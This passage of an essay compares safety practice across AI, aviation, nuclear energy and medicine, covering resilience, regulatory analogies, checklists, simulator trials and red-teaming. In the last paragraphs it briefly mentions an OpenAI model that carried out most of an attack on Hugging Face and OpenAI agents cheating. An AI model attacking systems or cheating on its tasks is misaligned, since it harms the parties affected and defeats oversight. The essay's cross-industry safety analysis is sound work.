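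Resilience also helps with rare hazards, because it can be tested. Nobody can observe whether a safeguard has cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If better hospitals and faster vaccine production would halve the deaths instead, they would save as many lives on average, and governments can measure much of the improvement in drills and ordinary epidemics.

The main obstacle to preparing jointly for AI failures is paying for it. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the response when prevention fails, because a company that pays to prepare receives only a small share of the benefits. Suppose that a shared emergency system costs $10 million and would save 1,000 companies $100,000 each. The total savings would be ten times the cost, but no company would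 spend $10 million alone to save $100,000. Mengesha proposes advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent coordinating bodies, adapted from nuclear safety and pandemic planning.

Resilience has limits when harm is fast or permanent. A company can restore stolen files from a backup, but a vaccine that takes six months to make cannot save people who die in the first month. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* concedes that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, while defenders usually have to wait. For harms nobody could recover from, safety has to depend mainly on prevention, however hard prevention is to measure.

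### How far an analogy can go

Several of these arguments borrow from other industries, and critics doubt that the comparisons are sound. Aviation is an attractive model because it is so safe. According to figures in MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stratospheric safety standards*, which looks to aviation for ways to regulate AI in health care, a passenger could fly every day for 25,214 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. But the industry went through a century of crashes before it reached that level of safety.

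*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is software with many uses, that private companies build it, that it changes quickly, and that governments agree much less about its dangers than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. There has also been only one nuclear age, so nobody can see what would have happened under different rules. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that most of the works do not depend on close similarity. Some borrow vocabulary, and others use a past failure as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals will not accept rules that lock in one country's lead, and it holds even though AI chips are very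 different from uranium.

In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan found that in nuclear energy, food, drugs and aviation, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, developers have to show that they meet it, and outsiders inspect them repeatedly. AI relies mainly on the companies' own judgement. A practice that works for both nuclear energy and food probably doesn't depend on the details of either, so it is more likely to carry over to AI. But companies in all four industries can specify what their products are and how they fail, whereas an agency that set a numerical limit for AI today would have no agreed way to measure whether a model met it.

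### Lessons in every direction

Medicine has already borrowed safety practices from aviation. In 2009 a team that included the surgeon Atul Gawande reported on a 19-item checklist for operating theatres, inspired partly by pilots' checklists. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients in the eight hospitals that tried it. In 2014 researchers in Ontario found no significant fall in deaths after 101 hospitals had adopted such checklists. The teams in the first study probably changed how they worked together, while some of the later ones may only have filled in a form.

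Aviation could borrow the controlled trial from pharmaceuticals. The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle an MCAS failure. Airline pilots already train in simulators every year, so Boeing could have simulated the fault without warning for 300 ordinary crews, after telling a random half about MCAS. If the assumption was right, about three crews would have crashed, and ten or more crashes would have been strong evidence against it. The method suits human error because people fail often enough to count. It could not test a one-in-a-billion hardware failure, and its results could be skewed because crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

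Aerospace and pharmaceuticals could both learn from how AI developers test. Developers pay outsiders to attack their products, and an aircraft maker could pay a separate team to look for a single-sensor failure that its own engineers had graded too leniently. Such a team finds flaws but cannot tell how many are left. Developers can also run the same model from the same starting point thousands of times to see what made it misbehave, which nobody can do with a crash or a patient. This works only while the developer keeps the model available, and OpenAI had locked away the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Drug regulators could use AI to read the written descriptions in doctors' side-effect reports, as METR used it to read transcripts, but they would have to watch for the AI believing what it reads too readily, a problem METR found.

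AI developers can borrow hazard analysis from aviation. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) suggested using failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers identify how each part could fail and what would follow. Engineers can list the parts of the filters, permissions and logs around a model, but not the parts of the model itself.

AI developers can adopt staged release from medicine, with a stated result that would halt it. Most drug harms appear in a single patient, so a small group can reveal the common ones, but some AI harms may appear only at scale. A trial with ten of OpenAI's agents might have revealed cheating, but it would not have shown what 1,200 of them would do once they found a message board.
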